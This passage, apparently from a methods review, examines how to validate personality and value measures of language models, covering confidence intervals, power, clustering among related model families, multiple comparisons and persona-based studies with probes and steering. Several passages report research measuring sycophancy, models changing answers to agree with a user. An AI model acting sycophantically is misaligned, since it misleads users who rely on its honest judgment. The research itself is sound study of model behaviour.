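Now suppose the 97% came from a pattern common to all the models, such as every model scoring about 4.5 on agreeableness and 1.5 on neuroticism. The gap between the two traits contributes a variance of 2.25. If models also differ with a standard deviation of 0.265, that adds a variance of 0.07, which is 3% of the total of 2.32. The models' scores could still be perfectly stable. The large gap between the traits would not lower a correlation computed across models for either trait, because it is the same for every model. But a difference of a quarter of a point between models would be hard to detect with any other measure.

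A shared pattern of this kind is plausible. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) tested nine models on seven psychological instruments in Chinese and English. The models had distinct profiles, but they shared a tendency to give more prosocial and self-controlled answers and to reject dominance and harmful intent. If developers all train their models to be the same kind of assistant, they reduce the differences between models that a validity correlation depends on.

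The remaining differences may not be specific to particular traits. Zierahn and colleagues found that four of the Big Five traits collapsed into one, with correlations of at least .92, and that post-training shifted scores toward socially desirable answers. A questionnaire with five scales may therefore measure little more than how favorably models present themselves. It could agree with a behavioral measure on four traits and still fail the discriminant check on all four.

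One objection is that the Big Five is the wrong set of traits for finding differences between models. Its traits summarize differences between people, even when the items are reworded for chatbots. Models may differ much more in how often they refuse, hedge or give unrequested advice. Zierahn and colleagues themselves call for evaluation methods developed for language models.

Contreras wrote such an instrument, and his 25 models did differ on it. The standard deviations between models ranged from 0.32 points for deference to 0.66 for responsiveness. These figures can't be compared directly with a 3% share, because a share also depends on all the other variance. The models also differed visibly on a standard Big Five questionnaire, so it isn't clear that the new items were responsible for the spread. Some of the spread may also be response bias.

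Meyer and colleagues are more hopeful about methods that model such biases explicitly. One approach they describe has models judge more than 100,000 words, then separates the judgments that all models share, each model's general lean toward high or low ratings, and its particular pattern of responses to individual words. Only that last part could distinguish one model's character from another's, and it may not predict behavior. With Contreras's guardedness scale, the models gave stable and different accounts of how guarded they were, and people could see real differences in how guarded they acted, but the accounts did not match the behavior.

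## How much a correlation across a few related models can show

The correlation of .40 between self-reported and human-rated verbosity came from 25 models. With 25 others, Contreras might have found .2 or .6, even if the questionnaire worked equally well. Researchers express this uncertainty with a *confidence interval*, a range around the observed correlation. If they drew many samples of models and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the correlation in the whole population of models.

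Nobody draws language models at random from a population, so the interval is an idealization. Someone choosing among 12 particular models may not need it. But a claim such as "this questionnaire predicts how models behave" also covers untested models. Testing one model can be enough to show that a model can have some ability, but it is much less clear how to generalize to all models, as *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out, partly because the models are not independent of one another.

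### Computing the interval

Sampling errors in a correlation are lopsided, because a true correlation of .8 leaves more room for error below it than above it. Fisher's z transformation stretches the scale to remove most of this:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

If the models are independent and the two scores are jointly normal, the error in z is close to normal, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. For a correlation of .50 across 12 models, the steps are:

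1. Transform the correlation: z = ½ ln(1.5/0.5) = 0.549.
2. Find the standard error: 1/√9 = 0.333.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives −0.104 to 1.203.
4. Convert both ends back with r = (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1), which gives −.10 to .83.

So a correlation of .50 across 12 models is compatible with a useless questionnaire and with an excellent one.

The same steps give an interval of .01 to .69 for a correlation of .40 across 25 models. Contreras reported a wider interval for verbosity, −.18 to .70. He used a bootstrap, which recomputes the correlation on 10,000 samples of 25 models, each drawn with replacement from the original 25, and keeps the middle 95% of the results. The difference matters because Fisher's interval lies just above zero, while the bootstrap interval extends well below it.

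GPT-5.4 Nano, the model with the extreme verbosity scores, probably explains much of the difference between the Fisher and bootstrap intervals. A bootstrap sample omits any given model with probability (24/25)^25, or about 36%, and the correlation is much lower without Nano. Fisher's formula doesn't account for this because it uses only r and n and assumes normal scores. The bootstrap interval is more believable here, although it also treats the 25 models as independent.

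*Power* is the probability that a study finds a statistically significant correlation when the true correlation has a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% level, the number of models needed is about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3

where z is the transformed true correlation.

| True correlation | Models needed for 80% power | Power with 12 models | Power with 25 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| .20 | 194 | 9% | 16% |
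| .30 | 85 | 15% | 31% |
| .40 | 47 | 25% | 51% |
| .50 | 29 | 38% | 73% |

Contreras estimated that detecting a correlation of .40 requires about 50 models. With 25 models, a study would miss a true correlation of .40 between questionnaire scores and behavior about half the time. A nonsignificant result from a dozen models is therefore very weak evidence that two measures disagree.

### Why more runs don't help with this

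Averaging repeated runs reduces measurement error but doesn't increase the sample size. The n in Fisher's formula is the number of models, so with 12 models the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of .50 runs from −.10 to .83, even if every score is measured without error.

Suppose a researcher asks each of those 12 models every question 30 times, gets the same answers every time, and enters all 360 rows into the analysis. The correlation is still .50, but the formula gives an interval of .42 to .57, even though the repeats add no information about a thirteenth model. Repeated answers may be independent draws from one model's output distribution, but *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating them as independent participants inflates the sample size and narrows the interval.

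The same thing happens with prompts. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses, but the same 350 prompts recurred across eight model variants and three conditions. Responses to the same prompt resembled one another, with an *intraclass correlation* of .171. The usual correction is the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average:

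design effect = 1 + (responses per cluster − 1) × intraclass correlation

The audit collected about 25 responses per prompt, which gave a design effect of 5.15. Its 8,830 responses therefore carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, and the published intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. The main effects kept their direction when the analysis accounted for this clustering. For a claim about models in general, the relevant sample is the eight models in the audit, all from one family.

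Contreras's verbosity result shows how much the choice of unit can matter. Besides correlating model averages, he computed a separate correlation across the 25 models for each of his 20 prompts. These averaged .22, and a test that treated the prompts as independent samples gave p = .008. But the same models, with the same self-reports, appeared in all 20 samples. The test therefore supports a claim that other prompts would also give positive correlations among these 25 models, but it provides little evidence about other models.

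He also analyzed the 906 individual human ratings. Adjusting the standard errors for clustering by model gave p = .011. When he resampled whole models instead, the interval included zero, and a mixed model with separate terms for models, answers and raters gave p = .10. Lin advises against relying on conventional cluster-adjusted standard errors when there are few clusters, so the other two results deserve more weight.

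### Counting related models

Even 25 models may not be 25 independent subjects, because models from one developer often share data, methods and sometimes weights. Related models are similar enough that researchers can reconstruct their family trees. *PhyloLM* (2024) adapts a method from genetics, treating contexts like genes and the words a model generates in them like alleles, the variants of a gene. The resulting trees recover known families and subfamilies. *LLM DNA* (2025) builds a tree from functional distances between models and generally recovers the order in which they were developed, without using release dates.

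A sample of similar models provides less information than a sample of the same number of independent ones. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models vote on whether software packages were relevant to cryptography. The models' answers correlated at about .52, so the design effect was 1 + 4 × .52 = 3.1, and the five votes provided as much information as about 1.6 independent votes.

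That calculation applies to an average or a vote on one measure. For a correlation between two measures, the penalty depends on how closely related models resemble each other on both. If n models come in families of m, and the measures X and Y are standardized to mean 0 and variance 1, the correlation r is roughly the average of the products XᵢYᵢ.

Suppose X and Y are unrelated, so the true correlation is zero. Let ρx be the correlation between two relatives' scores on X, and ρy the same for Y, and assume that models from different families are independent. The variance of the sum of the products is the total, over all pairs of models i and j, of

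E[XᵢXⱼ] × E[YᵢYⱼ]

This is 1 when i and j are the same model, ρxρy when they are relatives, and 0 otherwise. Each model pairs once with itself and m − 1 times with relatives, so the total is n(1 + (m − 1)ρxρy). Dividing by n² gives

variance of r = (1 + (m − 1)ρxρy) / n

For independent models the variance would be about 1/n. The *effective number of models* is therefore

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρxρy)

| Models | Families | ρx, ρy | Effective number |
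|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 families of 8 | .8, .8 | 7.3 |
| 40 | 5 families of 8 | .8, .3 | 14.9 |
| 40 | 5 families of 8 | .8, 0 | 40 |
| 40 | 20 families of 2 | .8, .8 | 24.4 |
| 20 | 20 unrelated models | – | 20 |

When 40 models come from five families, and models in the same family score very similarly on both measures, r varies by chance about as much as it would across seven unrelated models. Twenty unrelated models would therefore give a much more precise estimate of r. Testing more models from the same five families barely helps, because the effective number of models cannot exceed 5/.64, or 7.8, however many are added.

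Similarity among related models makes a spurious correlation more likely only when the models resemble one another on both measures. If a family's members give similar self-reports but behave in unrelated ways, their deviations on the behavioral measure tend to cancel, so the family can't produce a spurious correlation by itself. Resemblance on both measures is a realistic worry, though, because one training recipe can affect how every model in a family describes itself and how it writes.

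Ignoring relatedness produces false positives. A researcher who treats the 40 models as independent will call any correlation above .31 significant. But with an effective number of 7.3, chance alone gives r a standard deviation of about .37, so two unrelated measures would correlate above .31 roughly 40% of the time instead of 5%.

This problem affects the 25-model study less, because 13 of its 17 developers contributed only one model. OpenAI contributed four, Anthropic and Google three each, and DeepSeek two. When families differ in size, the average number of relatives per model replaces m − 1. In this study it is 26/25, or 1.04. If relatives' scores correlated .8 on both measures, the 25 models would count as about 15 independent ones. If they correlated .5 on both, the models would count as about 20. Contreras did not estimate these correlations, but he acknowledged that the effective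 sample was smaller than 25.

These effective numbers are rough. The formula assumes that the two measures are unrelated, so it is better suited to testing whether r differs from zero than to putting an interval around a large correlation. It also assumes that model families don't resemble one another, but developers train on much of the same web text and sometimes on the output of one another's models.

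### The same problem in languages and species

Anthropologists and linguists call this *Galton's problem*. Spanish and Portuguese share many features because they inherited them from Latin, so they are not two independent pieces of evidence that those features belong together. Biologists face the same problem with related species, and they first developed many of the remedies.

Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, reanalyzed a reported link between how many speakers a language has and how many distinct sounds it uses. Across 1,182 languages treated as independent, the correlation was .39, with an interval of .34 to .44. He then used *family-level random effects*, which split each score into a part shared by the whole family and a part specific to the language, and estimated a correlation for each part. The correlation was .58 between families and −.07 within them.

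Jäger concludes that population size and sounds do not influence each other directly, and that a third factor, probably geography combined with historical accident, produces the correlation between families. A similar pattern in language models should be interpreted more carefully. If a questionnaire and a behavioral test both measure caution, and developers differ in how cautious they make their models, the scores should correlate between families but may not correlate within a family whose members are all about equally cautious. So a correlation found only between families can still reflect the trait, but it rests on few independent cases and could also come from any other difference between developers.

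The simplest remedy is to keep one member of each family. Jäger and Wahle (2021), in *Phylogenetic typology*, describe it as an early approach in linguistics that preceded stratified sampling and mixed models. Their data covered 1,626 languages in 175 lineages, so keeping one per lineage would have discarded about nine-tenths of the languages. Keeping one model per family from Contreras's set would leave 17, and a correlation would then have to reach about .48 to be significant. The result might also depend on which member of each family the researcher kept.

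Leaving out one family at a time keeps more of the data. When Contreras did this, the verbosity correlation ranged from .20 to .47, and no correlation of at least .20 in size changed sign. This check gives some protection against a result that depends on a single developer. But it doesn't widen the confidence interval, and it can miss a pattern that two families produce together. In addition, 13 of the 17 deletions in his sample removed only one model.

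Random effects use all the data but need many families. With five families, the correlation between families is based on only five data points, so an observed correlation of .50 would have an interval of −.68 to .96 by Fisher's formula. Even with a large sample, the correlation at one level can remain uncertain. In a second example, Jäger tested whether languages that favor prefixes over suffixes also favor prepositions over postpositions. With 422 languages, the within-family correlation was .50, with an interval of −.67 to .98.

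Random effects also treat all languages in a family as equally close, so, as Jäger notes, they count Spanish as no closer to Portuguese than to Greek. *Phylogenetic* methods use the whole family tree instead. In Jäger's version, the expected similarity of two languages falls exponentially with the length of the path between them on the tree. Adding this to the family effects changed the within-family correlation for prefixes and prepositions to .35, with an interval of .07 to .62. The correlation for speakers and sounds stayed near zero, at −.04.

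Researchers could try this with trees like those in *PhyloLM* and *LLM DNA*, but the adjustment could be circular. Jäger built his tree from basic vocabulary and then tested grammar and sounds, whereas a tree built from how models behave may already reflect the trait under study. Adjusting for that tree could then remove the real differences along with the inherited ones. Traits also pass between model families when developers train on another company's outputs, much as neighboring languages borrow words, and Jäger's analysis leaves out such contact.

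### Comparing relatives with each other

Another option is to compare models only within the same family, which removes the effect of whatever they share. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) did this for a different question, whether models with more similar internal representations across languages also transfer skills between languages better. It used permutation tests, which repeatedly shuffle one score among the models and count how often the shuffled correlation is at least as large as the real one. One test shuffled scores across all models, while the other shuffled them only within families so that differences between family averages could not produce a significant result.

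For a validity correlation, the second test would show whether self-reports can be used to tell, say, which of two models from the same developer is more guarded. But related models may differ little in the trait, and a narrow range lowers the correlation. They also tend to differ in size. If larger models describe themselves as less guarded and also refuse less, the two measures will correlate within every family, even if size affects them for separate reasons. The multilingual study therefore also controlled for the logarithm of the parameter count.

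Models without relatives contribute nothing to a test based on shuffling within developers. In Contreras's sample, 13 of the 25 models have no relatives. The other 12 provide only eight independent comparisons, because a family of m models provides m − 1. Eight comparisons can detect only a very strong relationship, so a nonsignificant result would not show that the original correlation came only from differences between developers.

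### A matrix of 105 correlations

Small samples are an even bigger problem for the discriminant check, which compares many correlations. Suppose a study measures five traits by self-report, behavior and a probe. Those 15 measures give 15 × 14/2 = 105 correlations. Only 15 are validity correlations, while 30 are between different traits measured by the same method and 60 are between different traits measured by different methods.

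If two measures are unrelated, their correlation across n independent models has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1). At ten models this is .33. Even if all 15 measures were pure noise, about five of the 105 correlations between them would be significant at the 5% level, and the largest would typically be around .8. Some of the significant correlations would probably be between measures the researcher hoped would agree.

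A good instrument can also fail this check by chance. Suppose the true validity correlation is .50 and the true correlations with other traits are .20. With ten models, any given one of the .20 correlations will come out above the .50 correlation about a quarter of the time. In a five-trait matrix, each validity correlation has to exceed eight correlations between different traits measured by the same two methods. If the errors were independent, at least one of the eight would come out higher in about two studies out of three, and the instrument would fail even though its true correlations satisfy the check.

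Contreras had the same problem with a smaller matrix, which correlated his five scales with the Big Five across the 25 models. He used Holm's correction, which requires the smallest of the 25 p-values to be below .05/25, or .002. With 25 models, that takes a correlation of about .59, and his largest was .53. He wrote that the matrix had "almost no resolving power" for single cells and used it only as a rough description.

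Averaging groups of cells is more informative than comparing them one by one. Contreras's validity correlations for single traits had intervals of roughly ±.35 to ±.45, while the interval for their average ran from −.07 to .18. But averaging doesn't add models, so if one unusual model shifts several cells in the same direction, their average shifts too. Pooling correlations computed within many models can also reduce noise, though the result describes variation within models.

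### One unusual model, and choosing what to report

With few subjects, a single model can create a correlation. If nine models cover every combination of self-ratings of 4, 5 or 6 and behavioral scores of 4, 5 or 6, the correlation is zero. Adding a tenth model that scores 1 on both raises it to .71, with a p-value of about .02. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, is .29 for the same ten models.

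The tenth model may be unusually terse and correctly describe itself as terse, so it need not be an error. In that case, the result shows that the questionnaire can pick out one extreme model, but it doesn't support using the questionnaire to rank the other nine. A scatterplot shows whether a correlation depends on a single model, which readers can't tell from r alone.

Leaving out whole families can miss the influence of a single model. Without GPT-5.4 Nano, the verbosity correlation falls to about .11, but it never fell below .20 when Contreras left out whole families. The results differ partly because the correlation recomputed from his published scores started at .35 rather than .40. But leaving out the OpenAI family also removes three other models, whose scores may offset Nano's.

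Researchers can also produce strong correlations, without doing anything dishonest, by choosing what to report. Suppose 20 teams each test 12 different models, and the true correlation is .30. A correlation needs to reach about .58 to be significant, so only about three teams will find a significant one. If only those three publish, the published correlations will all be at least .58 and will average around .67, more than twice the true value.

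The same selection can happen within one study. If a study tests five unrelated pairs of measures, the chance that at least one correlation is significant at the .05 level is 1 − .95⁵, or about 23%, assuming the tests are independent. *From Prompts to Constructs* notes that this problem is worse with language models because researchers can easily try many prompts, settings and scoring methods.

In Contreras's data, the choice of prompts reversed the sign of two correlations. Self-reported responsiveness correlated .18 with human ratings across all 20 prompts, but −.42 across only the four meant to elicit responsiveness, with an uncorrected p-value of .043. The correlation for guardedness moved the other way, from −.14 to .35. Using only the targeted prompts would have been easy to justify beforehand, since prompts aimed at a trait should be the best test of it. But the human ratings of responsiveness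 on those four prompts had a reliability of about zero, and neither result survived correction for five tests. Contreras reported both sets of correlations, listed his departures from his preregistered plan, and treated the results from the targeted prompts as ideas for later studies.

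## One model answering as many people

A researcher who can't find enough unrelated models can instead create subjects by telling one model to answer as many different people. Every systematic difference between the subjects then starts with a difference in the prompt, so text chosen by the researcher can affect every measure directly.

### Fifty biographies in 25 wordings

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), a preprint that became a *Nature Machine Intelligence* article in 2025, turned each of 18 models into 1,250 simulated respondents. Each prompt gave the model one of 50 short biographies from a dialogue dataset, such as that of a person who gardens and bakes pies, and told it to respond in a way that matched the biography. The prompt then gave one questionnaire statement and a rating scale. The researchers wrote five ways of introducing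 the statement and five ways of wording the scale, which made 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 combinations, each treated as one respondent.

The researchers gave the model each statement separately, so its earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. For each statement, they took the rating to which the model assigned the highest probability, rather than having it write a reply.

Every simulated respondent completed two questionnaires about the Big Five traits, one with 300 statements and one with 44. Each pair of scores came from the same biography and wording. For each trait, the validity correlation was the correlation between scores on the two questionnaires across the 1,250 pairs. The models are old now, so the results describe how those systems behaved.

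| Model | Trained to follow instructions | Same trait, average r | Different traits, average size of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Yes | .90 | .39 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | .90 | .42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | .84 | .55 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Yes | .80 | .39 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Yes | .28 | .20 |
| PaLM 62B | No | .05 | .29 |
| Llama 2 70B | No | .00 | .03 |

Llama 2 70B and its chat version answered the same questions under the same biographies, but the correlation was .00 for the base model and .80 for the chat version. The base model, which had no instruction training, answered so erratically that its scales had almost no internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha was at most .07), and scores that unreliable can't correlate strongly with anything. Instruction training probably raised the correlation by enabling the model to use the biographies at all. Serapio-García and colleagues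 similarly suggest that the abilities behind instruction following also help models emulate personality.

A correlation of .90 is very high, but both measures are self-reports, and the biographies supply some of the answers to both. One biography includes the sentence "People notice how organized I am", and another describes someone as usually very shy. For most traits, though, a biography contains no direct information, so the model has to guess, for example, how conscientious a gardener who bakes pies would be. The correlation shows that it guesses consistently across the two questionnaires.

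The sample is also effectively smaller than 1,250, because the respondents share 50 biographies. The 95% interval around .90 would run from .89 to .91 if all 1,250 were independent, but it runs from .83 to .94 when the biographies are counted as the subjects. At least two of the biographies, one of a Tom who loves Italian food and one of a widowed photographer, appear twice in nearly the same form. Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledge that duplicating the personas did not produce the random individual differences that factor analysis requires.

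The wordings could also be a shared cause. If one way of introducing a statement leads a model to give higher ratings, it can raise the scores on both questionnaires. Averaging each biography's scores over its 25 wordings and then correlating the averages across the 50 biographies would remove this effect.

### Setting a trait with adjectives

In a second experiment, the researchers added adjectives to the biographies to set one trait at a time to one of nine levels. They used 104 adjectives, with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely". Someone fairly high in extraversion was described as energetic, talkative and bold, while someone slightly low was described as a bit silent and a bit timid. Combining five traits, nine levels and 50 biographies gave 2,250 prompts.

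The questionnaire scores followed the instructions closely. Flan-PaLM 540B's median extraversion score rose from 1.07 at the lowest instructed level to 4.98 at the highest, on a scale from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between instructed level and score was between .94 and .97 for all five traits.

Because questionnaires had so far been validated only against other questionnaires, Serapio-García and colleagues had the largest model in each of four families write social media updates under the same 2,250 prompts. They then used a separate tool, Apply Magic Sauce, to estimate personality from the text. Questionnaire scores correlated .67 on average with these estimates, compared with .38 for people.

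The comparison with people is misleading because nobody instructed the people to be extremely introverted or extremely extraverted. If the questionnaire and the tool work equally well in two groups, but the second group's questionnaire scores have u times the standard deviation, its correlation will be

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A correlation of .38 would rise to .67 in a group with 2.2 times the spread, so a wide enough range of personas could account for the whole advantage.

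The instruction also affects both measures directly. If the instructed level were the only link between the questionnaire and the posts, the correlation between them would equal the product of their separate correlations with that level. For extraversion in Flan-PaLM 540B, these were .97 and .76, which gives .74. The products average .65 across the five traits for Flan-PaLM 540B and .74 for Llama 2-Chat 70B. The match with the published .67 is rough, since the products come from the 450 prompts that targeted each trait and the .67 covers all 2,250. Still, two measures linked only by the instruction would correlate about as strongly as the published figure.

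The measures could be linked simply by shared words. The adjectives used to prompt for high agreeableness include "cooperative", and the longer questionnaire includes the statement "I value cooperation over competition". The adjectives for high neuroticism include "depressed" and "nervous", which were both among the most frequent words in posts by Flan-PaLM 540B's extremely neurotic personas. A tool that estimates personality from the words in a post may partly be detecting words from the prompt.

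The personas weren't necessarily superficial, since a model that writes anxious posts after being told it is anxious has changed its behavior. But it isn't clear that the questionnaire adds any information to the prompt. Researchers could check whether questionnaire scores still correlate with the posts across the 50 biographies that share one instructed level. If the correlation disappears, the questionnaire doesn't help predict the posts once the prompt is known.

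### A probe built from fictional characters

Personas can create the same problem for a probe. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano and Elizabeth Bennet. Their procedure had five steps:

1. The model answered a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each character. For every item it gave a rating and a short explanation in the character's voice.
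2. The researchers averaged the ten ratings for each trait to get the character's score.
3. They used the explanations as descriptions of the character. They told the model to respond consistently with a description, then gave it ten ordinary requests, such as one for three tips for staying healthy.
4. They recorded the activations at every layer, at the last token of the prompt and averaged over the prompt and over the answer.
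5. They averaged the activations of all characters with the same score on a trait, and used linear regression to predict the score from the averaged activations.

The regression has the form

score = w · a + b + error

where a is an averaged activation and the weights w give the probe's direction.

The labels in step 2 and the descriptions in step 3 come from the same answers. For example, playing Logan Roy, the media tycoon in *Succession*, the model strongly agreed with "I feel little concern for others" and explained that he puts his own interests ahead of other people's feelings. The rating lowered Roy's agreeableness score, and the explanation became part of the prompt the model processed while the researchers recorded its activations. The probe can therefore recover the score by detecting that the prompt describes a selfish man, even if the model's health tips are no more selfish than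 usual.

This overlap is most direct when the activations are averaged over the prompt, because the prompt contains the description. The overlap is less direct when the activations come from the answer, but the model still had the description in its context when it wrote the answer.

A good fit in step 5 would be weak evidence anyway. Ten ratings from 1 to 5 have only 41 possible averages, so each trait has at most 41 data points if the ten requests are pooled, and 410 if they are kept separate. An activation in a model this large contains thousands of numbers, and a regression with that many free weights can generally fit 410 points exactly, whatever the scores are.

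In the more informative test, Frising and Balcells put adjectives with known links to each trait into a new prompt outside the questionnaire. The probes separated adjectives for the high end of a trait from those for the low end, most clearly in the middle to late layers. So the directions aren't limited to the wording of the questionnaire's 50 items. But like the questionnaire, the new prompts contained words for the traits, so this test can't show whether the probes detect the model's own tendencies or the subject of the text.

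One way to separate the labels from the descriptions is to compute the scores from half of the items and take the descriptions from the other half. A better way is to use scores from people. Frising and Balcells chose their characters from an online personality test, which they note provides an empirical baseline for them. If a probe fitted to human ratings of Tony Soprano also predicted how the model behaved when playing him, shared text would be a much less likely explanation.

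*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) is another case in which the probe and its test both start with a written instruction. Karny et al. built trait directions for a small Llama model from pairs of opposing prompts, such as a request for compassion and a request for detachment for the empathy trait. They then had another model, Claude Haiku, write 25 new prompts per trait to express it at levels from 1 to 5. The requested level explained from 34% of the variance in probe scores (for hallucination) to 90% (for the best trait), or correlations of about .58 to .95.

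Karny and colleagues took these scores from the last token of the prompt, before the chatbot had replied. The correlations therefore show that the probe can score an instruction. Karny and colleagues also used the same 25 prompts to choose the layer with the best fit, which somewhat overstates the fit. In separate checks, shorter prompts with equivalent meaning produced larger scores, so the probe responded to something besides the trait.

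The study then used the probe as the standard for judging people's predictions. Eighty participants designed chatbots and predicted their traits, and their predictions differed from the probe scores on 11 of 15 traits. Karny and colleagues concluded that users misjudge their chatbots. But the predictions, the probe scores or both could be wrong, and only measuring the chatbots' actual replies could show which.

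### Steering the probes

Frising and Balcells also used their directions to steer the model. In a forced-choice test of extraversion, the model had to pick the five statements that fitted it best from five extraverted and five introverted ones. With the direction from the averaged prompt activations, stronger steering moved the choices steadily from one set to the other. The direction from the last token worked less well and never reversed the choices completely.

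When the researchers added a description of an extraverted character to the prompt, the model kept choosing the extraverted statements, and steering had no visible effect at any strength they tried. In open-ended text, such as a reply to an unhappy customer, steering had little effect even without a description.

The forced choice is a self-report, and half of its ten statements came from the questionnaire used to build the direction. The steering therefore changed how the model described itself without an obvious change in how it wrote. That is suggestive, but the comparison is uneven. The forced choice gave a count, while the researchers judged the open-ended text by reading it. Some of the requests, such as naming the primary colors, also leave little room for extraversion. (Steering along a probe's own direction can change the probe's reading directly as well, which makes their agreement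 harder to interpret.)

### Raising or lowering agreement

A persona can raise or lower a validity correlation, depending on which measures respond to its wording. The earlier equations were X = aT + cU + error for the self-report and Y = bT + dU + error for the behavior. Here, U is the effect of the persona's wording. Suppose T has variance 0.25, U has variance 4, and averaging has reduced the error variance to 0.04 on each measure. Every coefficient is 1 except those listed as zero in the table.

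| Effect of the persona's wording | Calculation | r |
|---|---|---|
| None (c = 0, d = 0) | 0.25 / 0.29 | .86 |
| Changes both measures (c = 1, d = 1) | 4.25 / 4.29 | .99 |
| Changes only the self-report (c = 1, d = 0) | 0.25 / √(4.29 × 0.29) | .22 |

The two instruments respond to the trait equally well in all three rows. If the prompt names the trait, the instruction can shift questionnaire scores, text ratings and probe readings together, and they agree almost perfectly. If the prompt changes only how the model describes itself, most of the variance in the self-report is not matched by variance in behavior, and the correlation drops sharply.

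*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) reports a result close to the third row. The study gave 12 instruction-tuned models personas meant to make them agreeable. The personas raised self-reported agreeableness (regression coefficient 3.95) but had almost no effect on sycophancy (0.03, p = .67). In the sycophancy task, each model answered a moral dilemma, then answered it again after seeing a user's conflicting opinion. Changing its answer gave the model a higher sycophancy score.

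Agreeableness and sycophancy are different traits, however. Han and colleagues expected them to go together because of findings in people, but a kind and cooperative person can hold firm on a moral question. The agreeable personas may have made the models warmer in ways that this task didn't measure. The result shows that the self-reports failed to predict one plausible consequence of agreeableness, but it doesn't show that behavior didn't change at all.

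The contrast with the social media posts probably comes from the tasks. A model told to be talkative and bold has plenty of opportunity to express those adjectives in a post, but almost none when choosing between two answers to a dilemma, where even an instruction to be agreeable doesn't directly determine the choice. Behavioral tasks differ greatly in how easily a persona's wording can affect them, so a researcher can get a high or low validity correlation depending on the task.

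### Which traits go together

The discriminant check is harder to interpret with personas because the model fills in whatever the description leaves out. If its training data often describe outgoing people as curious, a persona described only as outgoing may also get a high openness score.

Suppose a researcher writes personas that differ in extraversion, and the model fills in openness so that the two traits correlate .60. Both traits have variance 1, and every measure adds error with variance 0.25. Two measures of extraversion then correlate 1/1.25 = .80, while a measure of extraversion and a measure of openness correlate .60/1.25 = .48. If the researcher instead writes personas for every combination of high and low extraversion and openness, and the model follows both instructions, the second correlation drops to zero even though the instruments are the same.

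In the experiment with plain biographies, correlations between different traits averaged .39 to .55 in absolute value for the four strongest models in the table above. Serapio-García and colleagues describe the Big Five as only weakly correlated in people. The correlations may be higher in the models because they inferred whole characters from a few biographical details, or because the wordings shifted many ratings at once. In several of the larger models, the same-trait correlations still exceeded all the different-trait correlations they were compared with, so the questionnaires separated the traits to some extent.

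The adjective experiment produced cleaner results. In one version of Flan-PaLM, the median openness score stayed near 3 on the five-point scale when the prompts targeted other traits, although conscientiousness and neuroticism scores changed more. Scores on one trait can therefore change without all the others changing, but the experiment doesn't show how the traits would covary across personas that weren't designed to separate them.

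The angles between probes can't settle this either. Frising and Balcells found that their directions for different traits were close to perpendicular. But across subjects, the covariance between two probes' scores is

cov(w₁ · a, w₂ · a) = w₁ᵀ Σ w₂

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Perpendicular directions can still give strongly correlated scores if the personas change the activations along both directions together. A discriminant check has to use the scores.

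### Do the changes carry over to everyday queries?

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested whether personas that change a model's questionnaire answers also change its responses to ordinary requests. They measured ten basic values, such as power and benevolence, with two established questionnaires. Their behavioral measure used 104 real queries, each with five prewritten responses. A sample of 681 people had rated how closely the responses matched their own thinking, and these ratings determined which responses were linked to which values. A model's score for a value was the average log-probability it assigned to the responses linked to that value.

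Even without personas, the methods gave different pictures of the eight open models. The rankings of the ten values from the two questionnaires correlated .74 on average within a model. Rankings from the questionnaires and from the response probabilities correlated only about .3. (Each data point in these correlations is a value, so they describe a model's profile and are not validity correlations across subjects.)

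Song and colleagues then gave seven of the models eight demographic personas. For each persona, they calculated how the ten values shifted from the model's answers without a persona, and compared these shifts with how the corresponding group of people differs in the European Social Survey. They measured the match with *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two sets of shifts have the same pattern, 0 when the patterns are unrelated, and −1 when they are opposite.

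| Persona | Longer questionnaire | Everyday queries |
|---|---|---|
| Male | .68 | −.59 |
| Female | .06 | .62 |
| Aged 20–39 | .95 | −.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | .89 | .05 |
| Right-wing | .70 | −.69 |
| Left-wing | .86 | .65 |
| Below university education | .53 | −.40 |
| University education | .10 | .35 |
| Average | .60 | −.03 |

On the questionnaires, the personas generally shifted the values in the same way that values differ between real groups (the match averaged .47 on the shorter questionnaire). The personas also shifted the response probabilities, by about half as much relative to the spread of each profile, but on average these shifts were unrelated to the differences between real groups.

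Song and colleagues read the opposite signs within each pair as incoherence, but adding any persona may simply have had one common effect on the responses. Men's and women's differences from the overall average point in opposite directions, so if the male and female personas moved a model's response probabilities in the same way, one cosine would be positive and the other about equally negative. The observed values were .62 and −.59, and the political and educational pairs look similar.

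Correlating scores across personas would remove an effect common to all of them, because the correlation depends only on how the personas differ. But that wouldn't restore the agreement here. If the male and female shifts were about equally large, −.59 and .62 nearly cancel, so the contrast between the two personas had almost no component along the human contrast.

One likely reason for the gap is that it is easy to tell what the questionnaire items measure. Seven of the models could usually identify the value or trait behind an item, with average F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) between .69 and .83. For the everyday responses, the average was .09. A model told to answer as an elderly person can recognize an item about tradition and give the stereotypical answer, but the value or trait is much less obvious in a query about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing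 with a friend.

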